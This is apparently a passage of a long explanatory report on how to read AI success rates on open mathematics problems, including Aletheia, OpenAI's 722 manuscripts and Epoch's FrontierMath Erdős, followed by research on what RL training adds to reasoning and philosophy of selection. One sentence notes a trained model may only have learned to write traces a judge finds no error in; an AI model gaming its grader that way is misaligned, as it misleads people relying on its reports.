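In the June and October rounds of First Proof, the organisers fixed the problems in advance and reported failures along with successes. Most other claims about AI and research mathematics come from people who choose which problems to try and which results to announce. Terence Tao said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and add that nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many problems were tried. Tao also complained that developers often leave out their costs, that the amount of human guidance is unclear, and that some of the solutions may already have been in the literature.

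Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the research institute Epoch AI have each attempted a large set of open problems, and the number each tried is known, at least roughly. Rates can therefore be calculated, but they measure different things.

### Aletheia and 700 problems marked as open

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. The site can list a problem as open because nobody has noticed a published solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found papers that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Weil deleted his post.

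Finding an old solution is still useful. Sawhney and Sellke, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), point out that mathematicians have wasted effort on Erdős problems that were already solved. They list ten problems for which they used GPT-5 to find a forgotten solution, and ten more with notable partial progress.

Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's website marked as open. An AI system screened the answers first, and human experts then evaluated those that remained. Jiang and colleagues report that this process addressed 13 problems. Aletheia seems to have found new solutions to five of them by itself, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature.

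Thirteen of the 700 problems is 1.9%, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this isn't a success rate for proofs, because it includes solutions found in existing papers as well as new proofs. The five new solutions are 0.7% of the total. Even that figure is uncertain, since at least eight of the 700 problems weren't really open, and nobody has independently confirmed that all the others were.

The automatic screening may also have discarded some valid proofs. If it discarded 3 in 11 of them, as Sun's step-by-step checker did, there would have been about seven new solutions before screening, of which five remained.

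The people making the final choice had to know the literature as well as check the mathematics. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 397, and Harmonic's Aristotle formalised the proof in Lean. Liu reports that the problem had already appeared on a 2012 test used to select China's Olympiad team. The Lean check could not have shown that the result was old. A solution may have been in GPT-5.2 Pro's training data, or the model may have worked one out independently.

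Counting solved problems isn't straightforward even when the proofs must be formal. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an experiment by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős statements in a public Lean collection and resolved nine of them (2.5%). The nine statements belong to seven problems, and the agent unambiguously settled only four of those. For one of the other three, the answer depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and the statement remains open under a third.

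### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as "a selection of ten results". The company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not reported how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

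OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. This claim was larger than the previous one and even harder to assess. Some mathematicians complained that they couldn't verify it without the proofs.

OpenAI published the proofs on 6 October and reported that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 "families" of related results. It is much more informative than the August release.

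CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees chose which results to publish, picking those that seemed especially significant to them and grouping them into families. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* similarly describes the manuscripts as the results that the company judged sufficiently significant. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't explain who chose the 4,000 problems or what made a result significant.

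If each of the 372 families of manuscripts answers one of the 4,000 problems, the share of problems solved is 9.3%. Dividing all 722 manuscripts by 4,000 gives a higher figure, 18%, because a family can include alternative proofs, companion arguments and consequences of the main result, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The true success rate could be higher than 9.3%, because the staff may have left out correct solutions to minor problems, or lower, because some of the published proofs may be wrong.

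Choosing proofs by significance can also increase the share that are wrong, since a false proof of a famous conjecture looks more important than a correct proof of an obscure one. Suppose a model produces 1,000 proofs, of which 50 are wrong. If the staff publish 30% of the correct proofs and 60% of the wrong ones, they publish 285 correct proofs and 30 wrong ones. The error rate rises from 5% to about 9.5%, even though nobody intended to mislead.

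Lean can remove this uncertainty for the proofs that someone has formalised. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. If each family has one main result, that would be about 156 results, or 3.9% of the problems attempted. The other 58% aren't necessarily less reliable, because formalising a proof can take far more work than writing it. The unit distance proof was 18 pages, and its Lean version has 1.2 million lines.

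On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 of the other 719. One day is too short to tell how many errors remain.

### One prompt for each paper

In February, OpenAI's staff chose among attempts at some of the First Proof problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company told Scientific American that nearly every paper this time came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people mostly selected among problems and results, not among attempts at the same problem. Free Press Journal mentions exceptions to the usual procedure, including a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which people also edited for readability.

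Outsiders can't confirm this account yet. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised readers to "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, so readers can't tell how much help the prompts contained.

OpenAI had consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. Engadget says the panel confirmed OpenAI's breakthroughs, but International Business Times Australia reports that the panel hasn't endorsed them. The second account is easier to believe, since a small panel would need a very long time to referee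 722 research papers.

OpenAI reported that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That average excludes the problems on which the model failed. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published family.

### Epoch's 68 problems

Epoch AI tried to avoid these difficulties by fixing the problems, the budget and the checker before running any model. Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark because the problems vary hugely in difficulty and importance. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He therefore picked 68 problems for Epoch from the 652 that were open in August 2026. A solution to any of the 68 would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

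Bloom calls the choice of problems personal and subjective. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so a single new idea might conceivably solve all seven. Three others concern the number of colours needed in a famous colouring problem. One asks whether it is 5, another whether it is 6 and the third whether it is 7, so proving one settles the other two.

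The list is also harder for AI than one would expect from its subject matter alone, because it leaves out problems that AI systems had already solved. People had been trying these systems on Erdős problems for more than a year when Bloom chose from those still open.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, numbers 74 and 126. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

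Astra's score is 2 out of 68 instead of 3 because Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count its disproof of problem 1, which it found in one attempt at a cost of $405. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. This allowed Astra to spend well over $300 per problem. Excluding the disproof is reasonable, but Astra might have paced its work differently if its remaining budget had been reported correctly.

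Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the harness. Across these attempts and the benchmark run, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

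Epoch also tried 56 of the other problems between two and five times each. All 172 of those attempts failed.

With one attempt and $300 per problem, Astra solves an estimated two out of 68 problems from this list. It solved five of the 68 at least once when Epoch retried and spent more. This second figure resembles pass@k, except that the number of attempts and the budget varied from problem to problem. Because Lean identifies the correct proofs, someone who paid for all the attempts would have five solutions.

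Extra money may have mattered more than extra attempts. Each of the ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and each of the four solutions to the other three problems cost more. Running Astra again with the original budget might have solved only the same two problems.

Costs can also mislead when they cover only successes. The cheapest solutions to the five problems cost $1,586 in total, or about $317 per problem. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, or more than $44,000 per problem solved. A company could truthfully publish the five proofs with only the cheapest costs, but readers would underestimate the total by a factor of about 140.

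### Why the rates don't give a ranking

| Attempts | Problems tried | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 700 marked as open | 5 seemingly new solutions | 0.7% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Lean statements | 9 statements resolved | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 published families | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt at $300 | 68 | 2 problems solved | 2.9% |
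| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 problems solved | 7.4% |

The attempts differ in what they count as a success, who checked the proofs and how much computing power they used per problem, so they don't establish that OpenAI's internal model is three times as good as Astra, or that Astra is four times as good as Aletheia. Unlike Aletheia, Astra also had to write its proofs in Lean. Epoch would give no credit to a model that found a correct argument but couldn't formalise it.

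The choice of problems could matter more than all of this. Suppose a model solves 1% of Bloom's 68 problems and 10% of the 584 other open problems on his website. Its rate would be 1% on Epoch's list and 9.1% on all 652 problems.

The sample is also too small to estimate a success rate precisely. If the 68 problems were a random sample from a larger collection, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. They aren't a random sample, so it is even less clear how far the result applies to other problems.

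Bloom's list provides a partial check on OpenAI's selection. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems on the list by 29 October, many of them at once in OpenAI's October release. Bloom, who is outside OpenAI, chose the problems for their importance before he could know which ones OpenAI's model would solve. The overlap between his list and the release is therefore better evidence of the model's ability than the 372 families, which OpenAI picked after seeing the results. The release can have solved at most 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%. Calculating the model's own rate would require knowing how many of the 68 OpenAI had tried.

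### A correct proof and a reliable prover

A low success rate doesn't mean that the successes were accidents. On the five solved problems and the 56 that Epoch tried repeatedly, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7.3%. If every attempt had the same chance, the probability of solving problem 74 six times out of six would be

$$0.073^6 \approx 0.00000015,$$

or about 1 in 7 million. Even the probability that any of the 61 problems would show such a run is less than 1 in 100,000. Astra can apparently solve problem 74 whenever someone asks, and it can't solve most of the others at all. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that its six disproofs contain three distinct arguments, so it wasn't just reproducing one text.

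The disproof of problem 1 also does not look like a lucky guess. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of $n$ such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. For powers of two, the largest number is half of $2^n$. The best construction before Astra lowered this fraction to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be made arbitrarily small. Mathematicians had known the question since 1931 without answering it, so there was no published solution to copy, although the proof may well combine known techniques.

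Because the rate is low, someone who spends $300 running Astra on a problem from Bloom's list will most likely get no solution. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs about $10,000 on average at this rate, which they think may be modest for an important open problem. That is a good reason to pay for many attempts, even though each one will probably fail.

The rate matters even more when nobody has checked the proof. Suppose a model correctly solves 3% of the problems it tries, and writes a convincing but false proof for 10% of the rest. The probability that a convincing proof is correct is then only

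$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.10 \times 0.97} \approx 24\%.$$

This problem affects OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts but not Epoch's five solutions, because Lean would reject the false proofs. The problem is more serious if the model often writes convincing false proofs.

Besides checking a proof, people still have to understand it and explain it. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that Astra's proofs are correct, but write that mathematicians haven't properly digested them yet. While trying to understand the disproof of problem 1, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. He regards his informal explanations as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

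People also have to find the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Daniel Litt, who finds in his own research that formulating the key lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Epoch's test can't measure that ability, because Bloom picked the problems and Astra received each one as a finished statement.

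## Selection during training: raters, automatic rewards and the model's own choices

GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each problem in Epoch's benchmark, so nobody could pick among its answers. During training, however, a reasoning model writes many answers to other questions, and raters or programs determine which kinds of answer it becomes more likely to write. The criteria they use therefore still influence the model's answers after training.

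### What raters teach a model

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual way to train on people's preferences, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Raters rank several answers by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
2. If several raters judged the same answers, the developers combine their judgements, for example by majority.
3. The developers train a reward model to score any answer as the raters would.
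4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it becomes more likely to write answers with high scores.

A common type of reward model gives answers A and B the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, and predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)})$. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the predicted probability is 88%. Training can also over-optimise here if it pushes the scores too high.

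Coyne distinguishes three roles raters can have. On the *extension* account, they apply the developers' standards to cases the developers have no time to judge, so the developers can overrule the raters. On the *evidence* account, raters provide independent evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. On the *authority* account, they have some right to decide because they represent the population, like a small legislature.

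OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 is an example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and one criterion for hiring raters was that they agreed with the researchers' judgements at least 75% of the time. When a model trained this way gives a single answer, that answer largely reflects the researchers' criterion, even though other people compared the answers used in training. Anthropic let its raters that year interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classifies as evidence. Coyne's example of authority is "jury learning", in which whoever deploys a system decides which groups' judgements count and in what proportion.

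Real projects often mix these roles. OpenAI also asked its raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater can't tell from this instruction whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own views. If raters interpret it differently, the reward model learns a mixture that none of them would endorse.

If the aim is sound reasoning, the evidence account fits best, and Coyne concludes that developers should then choose raters for their expertise. A rater's judgment is evidence that a proof is correct only if the rater can follow the proof, and otherwise it is evidence only that the proof looks correct. The reward model learns from both kinds of judgment.

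### One update in numbers

In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a test suite can replace the raters. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). One popular algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

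Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time, solves it by geometry 5% of the time, and gets it wrong 75% of the time. It writes eight answers, of which two are right, both by algebra. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. In a toy model with one adjustable score per approach, a moderate update adds 0.22 to the score for algebra and subtracts 0.22 from the score for wrong answers. The probabilities become 27.5% for algebra, 5.5% for geometry and 67% for a wrong answer, which raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 33%.

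Later in training, algebra might be at 70%, geometry at 5% and wrong answers at 25%. If the next group contains six algebraic solutions and two wrong answers, an update of the same size raises algebra to 77.6% and lowers geometry to 4.5%. Geometry becomes less likely because it didn't appear in the group, even though it never led to a wrong answer. An approach with a 5% chance of being used is absent from about two in three groups of eight.

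If all eight answers are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens 92% of the time when each answer has a 1% chance of being correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ideas therefore provide no signal in standard training.

### Do trained models solve anything new?

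In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of training teaches models new ways to reason, as many researchers had assumed. They compared trained models with the models they started from. For mathematics they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, and they also tested programming and questions about images. They measured what a model can solve at all by pass@k, with k as high as 1,024. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025.

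The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up or overtook them when k was large. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the largest Qwen base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves with GRPO and tested it at intervals, on 821 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and on MATH-500:

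| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Another trained version of this model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the base model solved the same 19 plus four others. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They infer that the training makes existing solutions more likely and doesn't add new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on traces from a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every k.

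Their data don't support the most general form of the claim. On MATH-500, the model was still ahead of its base model at k = 256 after 150 steps. Three of the six training algorithms they compared also finished slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH, by at most five problems.

Whether a solution "already exists" in a model also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2. With 1,024 attempts, the base model would already succeed 99.4% of the time, so training barely changes pass@k. But a user who gets a single answer is 100 times as likely to get a correct one after training. To match that with the base model, the user would need about 138 attempts and a perfect way to pick out a correct answer. Training does this selection in advance, so the user doesn't need an answer key.

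### Counting only sound solutions

A base model can also score well at large k by guessing. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the trace were correct. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each trace several times.

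Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up by the ordinary count, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead by the stricter count on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on MATH-500, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The researchers suspect this is because the training problems were all mathematical and had whole-number answers.

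This is a good reason to distrust pass@k on the AIME, but the stricter count depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the trained model may only have learned to write traces in which the judge finds no error. They read some of the disputed traces and agreed with the judge. Yue and colleagues had also read traces by hand, and found at least one sound trace for five of six very hard AIME problems that their smaller base model solved.

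Programming provides clearer evidence because it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model trained on mathematics and code, stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, again with up to 1,024 attempts.

They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the trace. Suppose 30% of a model's traces are sound, and sound traces lead to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed ones do so 20% of the time. Then 41% of the answers are right, and 66% of those have sound traces. Rewarding right answers therefore mostly rewards sound reasoning, but about a third of the rewards go to flawed traces. In their training run, the model eventually answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time. For those questions, typically only about 70% of the right answers had a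 sound trace, and training could no longer improve that share because nearly every answer got the same reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds that such rewards don't ensure that the answer depends on the trace.

### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result, and the 2025 project ProRL tested this. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept extending the range of solvable problems on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar kinds of task, but plateaued on others.

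Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a later version, ProRL v2, and 19 other trained models on physics and mathematics. Yang splits each gain at pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the token limit more often, giving more correct answers when finished, and "reach". Reach is the trained model's score on problems that its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the same figure with the two models swapped. Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. ProRL v2's whole gain on the main physics set came from finishing within its training limit of 8,000 tokens. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem and found that only five were real differences. Many of the others disappeared when the starting model got more attempts.

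Yang's starting models could already write long reasoning traces, and most of the 20 models had little or no training on physics. The results are good evidence of what such training usually adds, but not of its potential.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling average can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which may stop it from solving other problems. On two difficult test sets, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had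 failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. With the group formula above, the model would learn nothing from such problems, but the researchers describe rewards of +1 and −1, which can still make the failed approaches less likely.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) counts gains and losses separately. Ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4% new ones. Some of this turnover may be due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, 256 samples include a success 40% of the time, so almost half of the time, only one of two such runs of the same model would solve it.

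### Where the dispute stands

Several studies repeat the comparison at k = 256. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME problems. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used a smaller Qwen3 model and also tried a curriculum with guidance from a teacher. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of what a program should do.

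| Study | Task | Starting model, pass@256 | Trained model, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 450 steps | Omni-MATH | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | AIME 2022–2025 | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, plain GRPO | AIME 2024–2026 | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, with a teacher | AIME 2024–2026 | 57.8% | 70.0% |
| *AuXSpec* | Program specifications | 85.7% | 96.3% |

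*AuXSpec* is the clearest case of expansion. Its trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't solve in 256 attempts, and the reverse happened once. With eight attempts, the trained model did better than the starting model with 256. The gain from a teacher is less relevant to Yue's claim, because the teacher can supply ideas that the model lacked.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. Before that training, the model solved each of them within 64 attempts.

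The effect may depend on what the model already tends to answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training helps when the most common answer is right and does harm when the right answer is present but less common. A majority vote also fails in the second case.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how a model can gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 59% of the time.

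Reinforcement learning now appears to sometimes extend what a model can solve within a realistic number of attempts. Yue's account still describes most of the gain in ordinary training on mathematics, where the trained model mainly becomes more reliable at finding solutions that its base model finds occasionally. These experiments used small open models, so they provide little evidence about how much systems like GPT-6 Astra gain from their much larger training runs.

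### Choices inside one trace

A reasoning model can also propose an approach, check it, abandon it and return to an earlier one within a single answer. Yue and colleagues give an example from a base model that had no reinforcement learning. The problem describes a town of 900 residents, where 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a spade and all 900 own candy hearts. Of these residents, 437 own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three. The model has to find how many own all four.

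The model set up a correct equation but made an addition error and got −88/3 as the number of residents who own everything. It wrote that the number can't be negative and tried another approach, which ended in 900 = 1924. It rejected that too, returned to its original equation and got 73, the right answer.

Yue and colleagues picked this trace by hand from 2,048 samples as an example of correct reasoning, but its last calculation contains two mistakes. The model gives the sum of the four groups as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel. The model's checks caught impossible results but missed the wrong sums.

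Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied which choices within a trace account for the gain from training. With one attempt per problem, their trained model solved 19.3% of the AIME problems and its base model solved 10.0%. They then had the base model write the answers, but replaced its first choice of token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, alone raised its score to 13.2%.

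The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, against 0.3 for the base model. But when a fixed rule inserted "Wait" into the base model's text, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Three quarters of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording. How often a model writes "Wait" is therefore a poor measure of how well it checks itself. In Yang's own training run, such words became half as common, while accuracy stayed the same on the problems that the model finished both before and after training.

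The opening seems to matter especially for variety. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) finds that on Countdown puzzles, training narrows the range of opening approaches a model uses far more than it reduces the model's ability to carry out the others.

### The model's choice and the harness's choice

Suppose one model tries four approaches in a single trace and keeps the right one. Another model writes four separate answers, and a harness with an exact checker keeps the right one. The user sees the same result, but the single trace supports a stronger claim about the model, because the first model selected the answer without outside help and might do the same where no checker exists.

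The AIME results of Zhang, Lu and colleagues show how much this can help. In their larger run, the trained model was right 19.8% of the time with one attempt, while the base model needed four attempts to include a right answer 20.8% of the time. One answer from the trained model averaged about 6,500 tokens, and four from the base model would take about 13,000, so fitting more attempts into one answer doesn't fully explain the trained model's advantage. The base model would also need a perfect filter to pick out the right answer from its four attempts.

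The source of the selection criterion matters more than whether the choice happens inside the trace. When Gemini judged its own 200 solutions, outside code counted the verdicts, but Gemini still made the judgements. If VAL or Lean makes the choice, the criterion comes from outside the model, and the result is evidence about the model and the checker together.

A model's own choice is weaker evidence that the argument is sound. The model that answered 73 accepted two false sums, and a program that checked each line of arithmetic would have rejected both.

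## Whether selecting is part of reasoning

The model that solved the ring-and-spade problem did so by trying approaches and rejecting them, as people often do. If this is a normal part of human reasoning, it seems unfair to count a model's rejected candidates against it. But a person does both the guessing and the rejecting, while in many of the pipelines described so far something outside the model rejects the candidates.

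There are four positions on whether selecting is part of reasoning, most of them older than language models. One is that human reasoning is itself trial and selection. Another is that the credit for reasoning belongs to whatever distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Some philosophers argue that how an answer was produced matters as well as the answer, and others argue that a reasoner can be a system with parts outside the head or the model. Someone can hold several of these views at once.

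### People also guess and check

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. People produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, and keep the ones that do. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton describes an idea by how likely the person was to think of it, how useful it is, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. An idea can be blind even if it was predictable. For example, a student who starts every integral with the same substitution, without knowing whether it will help, is guessing blindly. Recalling that 7 × 8 is 56 isn't blind, because the person already knows the answer is right. Simonton wrote that half a century of argument hadn't settled whether Campbell was right, perhaps because neither side had properly defined creativity or blindness.

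The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that all adaptive improvement depends at bottom on generating options and testing them, according to Godfrey-Smith's summary in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018). Dennett arranged creatures in a tower according to how they do this. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection, while Skinnerian creatures also learn to repeat what brought them a reward. Popperian creatures can test an action in their heads and drop it if it would end badly, as a chess player does when she imagines a move and sees that it would lose her queen. Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have found out.

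Some people deny that they search at all. *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (Dennett, 2001) quotes Picasso's boast that he doesn't search but finds. Dennett didn't believe it, because he had seen an exhibition of dozens of Picasso's drawings that varied a single theme.

A more serious objection is that people's guesses are usually well informed. A plumber, for example, doesn't try tools at random. *The Principle of Blind Variation* replies, following Campbell, that the plumber's knowledge came from earlier trial and error. This answers the objection but makes the theory less useful here, because a language model's first guess also reflects selection during training. If past selection counts, every answer involves selection, and the theory no longer distinguishes a pipeline that keeps one answer in a million from a model that answers once.

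Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, objects that some learning isn't trial and error. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell comes before food by repeatedly hearing it before food arrived, not by trying out responses and keeping the successful ones. He also describes an animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A Skinnerian creature can learn to shake branches only after happening to shake one, whereas a creature that understands causes could work it out from watching. In an experiment on this kind of reasoning, two-year-old children succeeded and New Caledonian crows didn't. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether such an insight requires a trial in the head.

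Dennett (2018) calls his tower "idealized, oversimplified", and Godfrey-Smith agrees that selection has a kind of overall primacy, since animals that learn in other ways are themselves products of natural selection. This leaves the weaker claim that trial and selection are a common part of human reasoning but not the whole of it. Even on this claim, discarded candidates aren't evidence against reasoning.

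Godfrey-Smith also argues that a filter selects, in the relevant sense, only if it assesses the consequences of the options. A test suite does something like this when it runs a program and checks the output. A top-p cut-off, which drops tokens only for being improbable, doesn't assess consequences, and neither does a rule that keeps the shortest trace.

### Credit for whoever chooses

Dennett (1974) begins *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that "it takes two to invent anything." Valéry meant two parts of one inventor, one that makes up combinations and one that recognises which of them matter. He attributed genius much more to the second part. Dennett found this plausible, but asked whether it was a discovery about inventors or part of what "inventing" means.

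The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in *L'Invention Mathématique* that anyone can make new combinations of mathematical objects, but that there are infinitely many and most are worthless. He wrote that "invention is discernment, choice." In Kambhampati's Clever Hans argument, the person choosing already knows the right plan and waits for a model to produce it.

This position fits the experiment in which Llama wrote 10,000 answers to each mathematics problem. On more than half of the problems, the selection methods failed to pick a correct answer that Llama had written. Anyone who could have picked it out would have contributed something that the model and its scorers lacked.

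Poincaré warned, however, that the word "choose" suggests a customer examining samples one after another, when the samples would be far too numerous for that (reprinted in Brain Pickings, *French Polymath Henri Poincaré on How the Inventor's Mind Works, 1908*, 2012). He says the useless combinations never enter the inventor's mind, and he compares the inventor to an examiner who only sees candidates who have passed an earlier exam (The Marginalian, 2012). If he is right, something must narrow the options before anyone can choose.

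### Looking for an answer in random text

A calculation shows how much narrowing this takes. Suppose the generator produces pure noise, drawing every token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 50,000. Specifying one particular text of 100 tokens takes

$$100 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 1{,}561 \text{ bits}.$$

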